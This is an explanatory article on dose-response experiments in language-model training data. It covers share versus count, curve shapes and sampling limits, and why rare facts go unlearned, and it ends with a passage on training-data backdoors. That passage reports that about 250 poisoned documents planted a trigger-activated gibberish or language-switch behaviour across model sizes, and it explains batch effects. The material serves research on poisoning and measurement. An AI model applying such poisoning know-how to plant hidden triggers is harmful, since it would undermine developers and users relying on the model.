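# Dose-response experiments on training data: how a model changes with the share of one behavior

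## What is varied, what is held fixed and how to read the curve

A dose-response experiment measures how a language model's behavior changes with the amount of one kind of example in its training data. Researchers train several copies of the model on datasets that differ only in that amount, ask every copy the same test questions, and plot the behavior against the amount. The name and much of the method come from pharmacology and toxicology, where the dose is an amount of a drug or poison and the response might be the share of cells that die.

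A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the network starts from random weights and learns from a very large collection of text, often hundreds of billions of tokens or more. In fine-tuning, the pretrained network trains further on a much smaller set, often a few thousand questions with sample answers. Researchers can vary the data at either stage. The *target data* is the kind of example whose amount they vary, such as toxic web pages, source code or refusals. The *dose* is that amount, and the *dose curve* plots how the model's behavior changes with the dose, using a separately trained model for each point.

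### What comparing finished models leaves open

Much of the early work on code in pretraining compared existing models, which is cheaper than training new ones. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, explain why such comparisons settle little. Developers often keep their data and settings secret. Where they do publish a pair of models that differ in code, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, the code version is the plain version trained further on code. It has therefore seen more data overall as well as more code, and any improvement could come from either. A pair also gives only two points, with and without the extra code, so it can't show how much code was needed to produce the difference.

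Petty and colleagues call such comparisons observational. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe an interventional alternative. They take a saved copy of a model from partway through pretraining, edit chosen documents in the next stretch of data, rerun training on that stretch, and compare the result with the original model at the same point. They define the causal effect of the edited property as the resulting change in behavior. Under this definition, a property can have an effect even if the behavior has other causes and doesn't disappear when the property is removed. A dose-response experiment makes this kind of intervention at several strengths, so researchers learn whether the target data affects the behavior and how much of it is needed.

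Dose-response experiments take a lot of computing time. Petty and colleagues estimated that repeating their pretraining in full would take roughly 750 days on a single TPU, Google's AI chip, even though their models had only 374 million parameters. This is why dose curves tend to have few points, with few models trained for each point.

### Share, count and exposures

"Dose" can mean the share of training documents that are target documents, the count of target documents, or the number of exposures, which is how many times the model trains on a target document. If a training set of 100,000 documents includes 1,000 target documents, the share is 1% and the count is 1,000. Doubling the other documents, from 99,000 to 198,000, lowers the share to about 0.5% but doesn't change the count. Training for three passes over the original set gives 3,000 exposures without changing the share or the count.

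Copying target documents raises their share without adding distinct ones. If each of the 1,000 target documents is repeated ten times within the original set, they make up 10,000 of the 109,000 documents in each pass, a little over 9%. The share also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. If target documents are half as long as the rest, 1% of the documents is only about half a percent of the tokens.

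A bigger training set protects a model against a fixed number of bad documents if the unwanted behavior depends on their share of the set, but not if it depends on their count. An experiment that keeps the training set at one size cannot show which one matters, because share and count then rise in proportion.

Exposures are the easiest of the three to overlook. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned models on up to 6,000 harmful examples with two passes over the data, which makes at most 12,000 exposures. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used a similar number of target examples in its main experiment, 5,000, but made ten passes, which makes 50,000 exposures, more than four times as many.

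### Replacing other data or adding to it

Let m be the target share of a training set. Then

N_target = m × N_total

N_other = (1 - m) × N_total

In a *fixed-total design*, N_total stays constant and target data replace other data. In an *additive design*, N_other stays constant and target data come on top. Rearranging the equation for N_other gives the size of the training set that an additive design needs to reach a share m:

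N_total = N_other / (1 - m)

Starting from 100,000 other documents, the two designs look like this:

| Target share | Fixed total: other + target | Additive: other + target | Additive: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 + 0 | 100,000 + 0 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 + 10,000 | 100,000 + 11,111 | 111,111 |
| 50% | 50,000 + 50,000 | 100,000 + 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 + 90,000 | 100,000 + 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

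The bottom row shows why additive experiments stop at lower shares. Petty and colleagues varied the share of code using both designs. They went up to 90% with the fixed total but stopped at 50% with the additive design, where the training set had already doubled.

In both designs, something else changes along with the share of target data. At a 90% dose in a fixed-total design, the model trains on a tenth as much ordinary text as it would at 0%. If it then does badly at a language task, too much code and too little text explain the result equally well. An additive design keeps the amount of ordinary text fixed, but a model at a 50% dose trains on twice as much data as one at 0%, and more training usually improves a model whatever the extra data are.

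A little algebra makes the fixed-total problem exact. Suppose each target document adds *a* to some score and each other document adds *b*. The score is then

N_total × (b + m × (a - b))

and the slope of the dose curve depends on a - b, the value of a target document minus the value of the document it displaced. So a falling curve does not establish that the target data do harm. They may help, only less than what they pushed out.

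Baselines fix part of the problem with the additive design. For every additive mixture, Petty and colleagues also built a text-only training set of the same total size, so the two don't differ in the amount of training. But the baseline has extra text where the mixture has code, so the comparison is again a replacement and measures a - b. Because target plus other equals total, changing one of the three always changes at least one of the others. An experimenter can, however, run both designs and see which results hold in both.

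Clarke and colleagues held the target examples constant and added clean ones, so their larger mixtures took more training steps. To check that the extra steps did not explain their results, they trained a model on the target examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture needed.

The cleanest version of the fixed-total design is *matched replacement*, in which each question stays in the training set and only its answer changes from good to bad. Kaplan's main training sets always contain the same 6,000 medical questions, some with a correct answer and the rest with a subtly harmful one. Each higher dose keeps the harmful answers of the lower doses and adds more. Topic, format and amount of training therefore stay constant. The number of good answers still falls as the number of bad ones rises, but here we want to know a - b, the effect of replacing a good answer with a bad one.

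Matched replacement also provides a sensible zero-dose baseline, the model fine-tuned only on good answers. A dose curve measured against the original model would also include the effects of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. In Kaplan's tests, fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests by 19 percentage points. But many kinds of target data have no natural match. For example, there is no plain-English equivalent of a page of source code or polite equivalent of a hateful forum thread.

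### The shapes a curve can take

On a *linear* curve, every added percentage point of target data has the same effect. Petty and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results. A slope of 0.147 on one task means the line predicts accuracy 14.7 points higher with all code than with none. A fitted line shows the overall direction of the results but can hide their shape. On arithmetic in the fixed-total design, for example, the overall trend was positive even though accuracy peaked at 40–50% code and then tended to fall.

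In a *power law*, the effect is proportional to the dose raised to some exponent k, so doubling the dose multiplies the effect by 2^k. With k = 0.5, the dose has to quadruple for the effect to double. The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. It has no upper limit, so it cannot hold indefinitely for anything measured in percent.

A *threshold* curve stays at the baseline until some dose and then rises quickly. A *saturating* curve rises and then flattens, as further target data add less and less. Many curves do both and are S-shaped. A *non-monotonic* curve changes direction, so that a middle dose has the largest or the smallest effect. In one fixed-total experiment, Clarke and colleagues recorded an unwanted behavior in 0% of answers at a dose of zero, 58.7% at 30%, and 0% at 100%, so testing only the two ends would have missed the behavior.

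The shape of the curve also depends on what the horizontal axis shows. If every added target document has the same effect, the curve is a straight line when plotted against the number of target documents. In an additive design, the same results bend upward when plotted against the share, because with 100,000 other documents it takes about 11,000 target documents to go from 0 to 10% and about 33,000 to go from 40 to 50%. A logarithmic dose axis, which is convenient when doses run from 0.01% to 10%, also makes a steady rise look flat and then steep, because it stretches out the low doses. It is worth replotting the points on a linear axis before reading a threshold off the graph.

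### The Hill function

Pharmacologists usually describe a rise to a ceiling with the Hill function:

E(d) = E0 + Emax × d^h / (d50^h + d^h)

Here d is the dose and E(d) is the behavior measured at that dose. E0 is the baseline, the behavior at zero dose. Emax is the largest change the target data can produce, and it is negative if the data suppress the behavior. The curve levels off at E0 + Emax. The dose d50 is the one at which the effect is half of Emax. The exponent h sets the steepness. On a linear dose axis, the curve is S-shaped if h is above 1 and flattens from the start if h is 1 or less. Analysts of advertising budgets use the function in the same way, and *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (2026) calls the two forms S-shaped and C-shaped.

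To see what h does, take an invented behavior with a baseline of 2%, an Emax of 60 points and a d50 of 10%:

| Dose | Rate with h = 1 | Rate with h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 22.0% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 20% | 42.0% | 58.5% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 61.8% |

With h = 4 the curve has a steep stretch that most people would call a threshold somewhere between 5 and 10%, although the function has no such point. The effect is a tenth of its maximum when (d/d50)^h = 1/9 and nine tenths when (d/d50)^h = 9, so the dose must grow by a factor of 81^(1/h) to get from one to the other. That is 81-fold for h = 1 and threefold for h = 4. A "threshold" in this sense is a matter of degree, so a fitted h with its margin of error is more informative than the word.

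The function is also closely related to the power law. If x = (d/d50)^h, the function becomes E0 + Emax × x/(1 + x). When x is small, x/(1 + x) is nearly x, which is a plain power law in d. As x grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the curve levels off. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) puts power-law terms into the same x/(1 + x) form so that a model's predicted error can never exceed that of a model that has learned nothing.

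A Hill curve cannot fit every shape. It runs in one direction, so it misses any rise followed by a fall. It changes from steepening to flattening at most once, so it misses a curve that climbs in two separate steps. It also gives some effect at every dose above zero, which rules out a strict threshold. Such cases are not rare in pharmacology. In *An automated fitting procedure and software for dose-response curves with multiphasic features*, Di Veroli, Fornari and colleagues (2015) analyzed 11,650 curves from a screen of drugs on cancer cells. A more complex model described 28% of them better. Most of those, 16% of the total, showed a stimulating effect at lower doses and an inhibiting one at higher doses.

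Their remedy is to multiply several Hill terms together, each with three parameters. A curve with three phases needs nine parameters, and few training-data experiments test even nine doses. With only a few points, the data may support only a simpler curve, and *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025) recommends a power function in that case.

A share of training data can't exceed 100%, whereas a drug concentration can usually be raised further. If d50 is 80% and h is 1, even a training set of only target data gives 56% of Emax, so Emax itself has to be extrapolated. The parameters have a chemical meaning in some drug reactions but no comparable meaning for training data, so a good fit describes the results compactly but is not evidence of a mechanism.

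### Thresholds that come from the measurement

If a fine-tuned model gives no bad answers in 800 samples, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence, so the result doesn't show that the dose has no effect. If the true rate is p, the chance of 800 clean answers in a row is (1 - p)^800, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.37%. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives roughly the same limit. If a million users each got one answer, a rate of 0.4% would mean about 4,000 bad answers.

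A steady rise can look like a threshold this way. Suppose the true rate of bad answers grows linearly, from zero at a zero dose to 2% when all the data are target data. At a dose of 1%, the true rate is 0.02%, and 800 samples contain no bad answers 85% of the time. At a dose of 5%, the true rate is 0.1%, and 800 samples contain none 45% of the time. So in more than a third of such experiments, the samples at both low doses contain no bad answers, while those at 50% and 100% contain around eight and sixteen.

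Telling small rates apart takes a lot of data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and replies to the same question are not independent. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between answers to paraphrases of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance triples, 800 replies give as much information as about 270 independent ones, and a model that gave no bad answers could still have a true rate of 1.1%. Kaplan argues that if all 800 replies answer the same eight questions, as in one widely used test of misalignment, the effective sample size is eight.

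Adding questions makes a dose curve more reliable than collecting more answers per question does. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for cases where a model's alignment score moved against the general trend of its training. With 24 questions, each answered 100 times, these reversals reached 16–17 points on a 100-point scale. With more than 200 questions, the largest were 2–5 points. A ten-point bump in a dose curve from a short questionnaire may therefore be noise.

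Pass/fail scoring can make a gradual change look like a sudden jump, even with unlimited samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows this for models of increasing size, and the same arithmetic applies to doses. Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 100, the ratings are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 10, and an answer counts as bad above 50. As the average rises from 20 to 30, 40, 50 and 60, the share of bad answers rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The share follows a steep S-curve even though the average rises in a straight line. Publishing the raw scores alongside the pass/fail rate takes no extra work and shows whether the cutoff produced the jump.

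The shape of the curve can also depend on the test conditions. When Kaplan's medical-advice models reasoned before answering, they showed no detectable shift up to a 75% dose and a clear one at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same models shifted steadily as the dose grew.

The spacing of the doses limits how precisely an experiment can locate the start of the rise. Someone who tests 1%, 10% and 100% and sees an effect only at 100% has located it only to somewhere between 10% and 100%. Toxicologists have long argued about this problem, because regulators have traditionally based safety limits on the highest tested dose at which a study detected no harm. For pesticides they mostly still do, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process*. Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017), in *use of the benchmark dose approach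 in risk assessment*, guidance for the same authority, object that this "no effect" dose depends on which doses the experimenters chose and on how much their study could detect. Small groups of animals reveal only large effects, so weak studies tend to report higher "no effect" doses. This creates a perverse incentive to run weak studies. Developers of language models have the same incentive, because drawing fewer samples tends to make the training data look safer.

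An alternative is to report a benchmark dose. The analyst picks a small change in advance, such as 5% over the baseline, fits a curve to all the doses, and reports the dose at which the curve reaches that change, with a confidence interval. Other people could check a claim such as "bad answers rise by one point at a dose somewhere between 8 and 20%", though it would be less striking than "a threshold at 10%".

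An experiment can also test for a threshold directly instead of leaving readers to look for one by eye. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) tested a theory that children learning a language keep a grammatical rule until its exceptions pass a critical number. The experiment trained small models on sets with varying shares of exceptions and averaged three models per point. Where the models learned the rule at all, accuracy declined gradually as exceptions increased, with no sudden break.

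### When the same data give different models

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. This usually adds a little scatter to the results, but it can cause a more serious problem near a jump in the dose curve.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, for each data mixture. They reset each copy's final layers to random values, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or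 higher.

Almost none of these models score near the average for the 10% dose. A researcher with one run per dose would see a sudden jump, and whether it came at 10% or later would depend on chance. Zhao and colleagues argue that in such cases the probability that a run succeeds changes gradually. The split also appeared when they measured the model's loss, a continuous score, so the scoring cutoff does not explain it. More target data does not always remove the split. In a grammar task, some runs settled on the wrong rule even when all the sentences meant to steer the choice favored the right one.

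A split between successful and failed runs can also make an average curve non-monotonic. In a counting task that varied model size instead of data, average accuracy dipped over part of the range only because fewer runs succeeded there. The average among successful runs showed no dip. So if a dose curve is non-monotonic, the individual runs should be checked before trying to explain why the curve changes direction.

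A small number of runs can miss one of the groups. If each run is equally likely to land in either group, three runs all land in the same one a quarter of the time, and five runs do so about 6% of the time. Petty and colleagues trained five models per mixture, and Clarke and colleagues mostly trained at least three. Kaplan repeated only the 75% and 100% doses, and the second runs agreed with the first within the margin of error. For a claimed threshold, extra runs are most useful at the doses just below and just above the jump.

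## Why a small share of facts may not be learned at all

Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that when facts made up less than a threshold share of the training data, their models learned almost none of them, even after very long training. By contrast, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many pretraining documents relate to the question. That result suggests a gradual dose curve, on which every added mention helps a little.

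### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A model can't infer such facts from anything else it has learned, so it has to store each one separately. The researchers mixed the biographies into ordinary web text in varying shares and trained models on the mixtures. The models used the design of Pythia, an open family of language models, and had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

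To measure memorization, the researchers gave a trained model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "was born in", and took its most likely continuation. A fact counted as memorized only if the continuation matched the true value exactly. Accuracy is the share of facts memorized.

The accuracy of the model with 70 million parameters (70M) stayed near zero at every share up to 25% and improved only above 30%. At an 80% share it reached 87%, so the model could store most of the facts. A 410M model, which had more biographies to learn, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached about 80% accuracy at 40%. Gu and colleagues also trained with three random seeds and saw the same pattern. This check matters because chance differences between training runs can produce a false jump, as Zhao and colleagues showed.

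Gu and colleagues tested whether models fail at low shares because they see each biography too few times. They kept training the 70M model at a 20% share until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it still failed to learn them. By comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that 1,000 exposures are enough for a model to fill its capacity when it trains only on similar biographies.

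Gu and colleagues also measured how much training a model needs to reach a given accuracy at different shares. If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the share would double the training time. At low shares, the training time grew faster than that as the share fell.

### How limited capacity produces a threshold

A network with a fixed number of parameters can store only a limited amount of information, and capacity used to store a biography is not available for anything else. Training lowers the average prediction error over the whole mixture, so the best use of a small amount of capacity is whatever lowers that average the most. Gu and colleagues compare this to the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items.

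A simplified case shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose a small amount of capacity can either store one more fact or improve the model's predictions of web text. Let v be the improvement on the biographies from storing the fact, and w the improvement on web text from using the same capacity there. If biographies make up a share r of the data, the first option lowers the average error by r × v and the second by (1 - r) × w. Storing the fact is the better option when

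r × v > (1 - r) × w

which rearranges to

r > w / (v + w)

With v = 1 and w = 0.25, the threshold is 20%, so the capacity is more useful for web text at a share of 19% and for the fact at 21%.

Because the biographies are random, knowing where one invented person was born doesn't help the model predict anything about anyone else, and storing the last biography reduces error as much as storing the first. The comparison therefore has the same result for every biography, so the model learns either almost none or a great many. The inequality doesn't include training time, so further exposures don't help a model that has already found the best use of its capacity.

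As a model's capacity grows, additional capacity improves its predictions of web text less and less. A little capacity used for spelling and common grammar helps on almost every page, while further capacity helps with rarer and rarer patterns. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) bases a separate theory on the same order, in which models learn common syntactic patterns first and rarer pieces of knowledge as they grow.

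### Why a larger model needs a smaller share

A larger model has already learned the common patterns of web text and has only rarer ones left to learn, so its w is smaller. If w falls from 0.25 to 0.1 while v stays at 1, the threshold drops from 20% to about 9%.

How fast w falls follows from the way prediction error shrinks as models grow. Measured on web text, the error is roughly

C + A × M^(-α)

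where M is the model's capacity and C, A and α are positive constants. The gain from a little extra capacity is the steepness of this curve, which is proportional to M^(-(α + 1)). When w is much smaller than v, the threshold w / (v + w) is nearly w / v, and so

critical share ∝ M^(-(α + 1))

This is the power law that Gu and colleagues derive. Since α is positive, doubling the model's size more than halves the critical share. With α = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the size divides w by about 2.5, which is roughly the drop from 0.25 to 0.1 above, and a tenfold increase divides it by about 20.

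The same formula predicts how abrupt the jump should be. Every stored fact takes capacity away from web text, which raises w for the next fact. Suppose again that α is 0.3 and the first fact becomes worth storing at a 20% share. The last fact then becomes worth storing at about 22% if all the facts together need a tenth of the model's capacity, and at about 38% if they need half. So a small collection of facts should go from unlearned to learned over a narrow range of shares, and a large collection over a wider one.

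Gu and colleagues tested the effect of model size directly by keeping the mixture the same and varying only the model. As the models grew past a critical size, they went from memorizing very few biographies to memorizing most. Comparing the 70M and 410M curves can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger model also had more biographies to learn. When more people share the same number of training tokens, each person comes up less often, so v falls and the threshold rises.

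### Rules and real facts

Random biographies are an extreme case because nothing about them generalizes, so Gu and colleagues also mixed in problems about finding the slope of the line through two points. A model must learn a rule to solve these for new points, but accuracy showed a similar jump. Learning a rule also takes capacity, and it benefits the model only if the problems come up often enough.

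Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, use information theory to reach a compatible result. They divide the information a model holds about its training data into rules, individual facts and traces of which examples it was trained on, and show that all three share one limited total. In their experiments with facts about relations, adding facts that follow from other facts did not necessarily make a model better at telling true individual facts from false ones. Larger models suffered less from the trade-off.

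They also calculate how many false facts a model must accept when it lacks information. For random facts that are rare among plausible alternatives, a model whose confidence scores carry R nats of information per fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits) must accept at least a fraction e^(-R) of the false facts if it accepts every true one. With one nat per fact, that is 37%. Getting down to 1% takes at least 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. Moving the confidence cutoff can reduce false positives only by also rejecting true facts, so a stricter cutoff can't make up for facts the model has not stored.

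Researchers can't set a fact's share of the training data for a finished model trained on real text, and they often don't know it. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in. Using PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of known popularity, they estimated how popular a subject had to be for a given open model to answer reliably. Within a family of models, the required popularity fell roughly as a power law as model size increased. That fits the theory, but the comparison is observational, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurs in training data.

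Other work on finished models finds gentler curves. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), recall rises along an S-curve from a floor to a ceiling as models grow and topics become more frequent. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports two thresholds in how accurately a model reproduces the bibliographic details of scientific papers, at about 90 and 1,248 citations.

The lower figure is the midpoint of a smooth fitted curve, equivalent to a Hill function with an exponent of about 0.5. On that curve, citations would have to grow more than 4,000-fold to raise the score from 10% to 90% of its range. The higher figure is where near-perfect scores began in the data. Neither is a threshold in the sense of the biography experiments.

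Both kinds of result can be right. Real facts differ in length, in how many ways people phrase them, and in how much they share with other facts. If each fact has its own critical frequency, an average over thousands of them will be smooth.

### Fewer facts, or fewer words per fact

If the share of factual text has to stay small, the remaining option in the formula is to raise v. One remedy Gu and colleagues propose is to drop some of the facts at random while keeping the total share the same. With half as many people, each comes up twice as often and v doubles. In the worked case with w = 0.25, the threshold falls from 20% to about 11%. The model can't learn the facts that were left out, so this only makes sense when it would otherwise learn very few.

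Their other remedy is to add shorter phrasings. A biography uses many tokens for words like "received her degree from", whereas a bare list of a name and its attributes states the same facts in far fewer, so more statements of each fact fit into the same share. Gu and colleagues tested both remedies on real biographies from Wikipedia, and each increased how many facts models learned at a small share.

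A model can learn more facts from a training set that contains fewer of them. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) use the training loss to limit how many facts the data contain and to even out how often each one appears. With this method, a model with 110 million parameters trained on an annotated copy of Wikipedia memorized 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training. That matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

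*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) offers an explanation other than limited capacity for why models fail on rare facts. Each exposure slightly raises the probability the model gives a fact, but the model then gradually forgets it. If the next exposure comes too late, the gains don't add up. Both remedies shorten the gap between exposures, so they should help under this explanation too, and their success doesn't prove that capacity is the bottleneck.

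### Is the model ever fully trained?

The theory describes a model that has a fixed capacity and already uses it as well as possible. There is good evidence that capacity is fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on biographies alone, with 1,000 exposures to each fact. The best stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found a similar ceiling for ordinary text. Once a dataset was too large to fit, the total amount memorized stayed constant, and the model stored less about each passage.

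The assumption of full training is much less safe. With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Their experiments with junk data suggest that slow learning can look very much like a shortage of capacity. An eighth of the training tokens came from the biographies to be learned, and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people. After 100 exposures, the models could store as little as a twentieth of the useful knowledge they could store without junk, even though the best use of limited capacity would be to store the useful biographies first. If there are 200,000 people in the useful set, each comes up about 70 times as often as each person in the junk.

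More training reduced the shortfall to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000. These factors are lenient because their baseline is 100 exposures without junk. Measured against 1,000 exposures without junk, the shortfall at 1,000 exposures would still be about 2.6-fold.

Starting each useful biography with a special token also helped, cutting the loss after 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. The token changes neither the share of facts nor how often each appears, so the inequality does not explain why it helped. It evidently made the useful facts easier to learn in the time available.

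In another of their tests, which bears on forgetting, the junk consisted of endless variations on the biographies of only 1,000 people, and it did no harm. The gaps between exposures to a useful fact were as long as before, so the length of the gap cannot be the whole explanation, and the data in between also matters. The model soon learns all it can from junk about 1,000 people, which in the simplified case means that w drops to almost zero.

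Web text falls between these two kinds of junk. It is fairly repetitive, but a small model never runs out of patterns to learn from it. This may be why extra training enabled the model to learn the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment but not in Gu and colleagues' run with 3,000 exposures. That run is good evidence that the failure wasn't simply due to too little repetition, but it doesn't rule out that the model would have learned the biographies after 30,000 exposures. The steep rise in training time at low shares is compatible with either a true barrier to learning or a very long delay.

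A model can also fail to learn some facts when it has capacity to spare. In *Capacity Matters* (2025), a small model memorized 46,811 facts when trained on 50,000, but 86,776 when trained on 100,000. The researchers could not explain why it missed the remaining 3,000 or so in the smaller set. A shortfall of a few percent can therefore occur without a lack of capacity, but this result does not explain why a model would learn almost nothing.

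Speed and capacity can each set a threshold in the same system. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained networks on varying numbers of tasks. As the number of tasks grew, memorizing them took longer, and past a certain number the network developed a general solution before it finished memorizing them. At a higher number, the network probably ran out of capacity to represent the tasks separately. To tell which kind of threshold an experiment has hit, researchers can train for longer at a dose just below it. Longer training should lower the threshold if speed set it, but not if capacity did.

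### What this means for small pilot runs

Developers often test data mixtures on small models before an expensive run, but the biography experiments show that these tests can mislead. Suppose rare medical facts make up 5% of a mixture and a 70M pilot model learns none of them. The developer might drop the facts as useless, or raise their share to 40%, leaving less room for other data. A model a hundred times larger might have learned them at 5%. Conversely, a small model can learn almost none of the facts from a mixture that works for a large one.

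Pilots at several model sizes are more informative. If each size has a measurable threshold, the power law can be used to extrapolate to the full model. The pilots need to contain the same facts as the final run, because a smaller set would repeat each fact more often and lower the threshold. They also need to run past the early plateau described in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), during which models learn hardly any individual facts. A pilot that stops there will show zero facts learned, whatever the mixture.

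Exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, so it helps to also record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In a pilot, more training may be worth paying for if the model is learning slowly, but not if it isn't learning at all.

This kind of extrapolation predicts how much a large model will memorize, but predicting which passages it will memorize is harder. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, reports that attempts to do this with smaller or partly trained models have not worked well enough. It also reports that models absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that, which complicates any theory based on capacity alone. Very early in training, models may not yet have learned enough language to store a passage.

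The same caution applies to data that developers don't want a model to retain, such as personal details. If a small model can't reproduce them at a given share, a larger one trained on the same mixture still might. The threshold for facts also doesn't protect against every small dose. It arises when thousands of unrelated items each need their own capacity. But a backdoor is a single behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, and a few hundred documents can be enough to teach it.

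## Backdoors: does the number of examples or their percentage matter?

A backdoor's *trigger* is the feature that sets it off, such as an odd string of characters or a date. A *poisoned example* is a training example that teaches an unwanted behavior, whether an attacker or a researcher put it there. For years, most researchers stated the dose of poison as a percentage of the training data. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work mostly kept the dose at 5% or lower, because an outsider can usually influence only a small part of the data.

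If a backdoor needs a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether backdoors need a fixed percentage. It cites, as an example, a 2024 pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues, which assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is about 155,000 documents of average length.

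Some earlier studies reported results by the number of poisoned examples. In one experiment in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), a model misclassified 55.6% of the targeted texts with 100 poisoned examples, 71.6% with 200, and 77.6% with 400. But Souly and colleagues point out that the earlier fine-tuning studies had not tested how the result changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

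### The same few hundred documents in 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. For each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained three models at each of the three doses, or 72 models in total.

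The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. This backdoor is easy to measure during pretraining, whereas one that overrides refusals can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 text openings with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to guess as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a success.

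With 100 documents the backdoor failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
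| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

So the share fell more than 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and the backdoor worked about equally well.

Both model size and the amount of clean text increase down the table. If bigger models learn from fewer examples while extra clean text dilutes the poison, the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the usual text vary the clean text fourfold while the model stays the same size. They gave similar results, so dilution is weak at most. However, fourfold is a much narrower range than 20-fold, and a small effect could have been missed.

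The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 worked but tested no dose in between, so fewer than 250 might also be enough.

### Different poison rates in one stretch of training

In a second test, Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through pretraining and trained it for 300 more steps. This backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%.

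Every run had the same length, so comparing the finished models can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned passages from the effect of their percentage. But Souly and colleagues also measured the backdoor at many points during training. Each step used 1,024 passages of text, so a run at 5% gets through 300 poisoned passages in about six steps, while a run at 0.1% takes nearly all 300 steps and processes 50 times as much text. When they plotted the backdoor's success against the number of poisoned passages used so far, the runs lay on nearly the same curve.

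The amount of clean text before the poison made little difference either. The researchers gave the same poison to copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and almost at the end. With the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor well within four fully poisoned batches.

The model needed more poisoned passages to learn the backdoor when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. A model updates its weights once per batch, using the average over all the examples in it, so even a batch with 500 poisoned passages produces only one update. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples. In a long pretraining run with 250 scattered poisoned documents, nearly every one lands in a different batch, so the number of poisoned documents is almost the same as the number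 of poisoned updates.

### How backdoors fade

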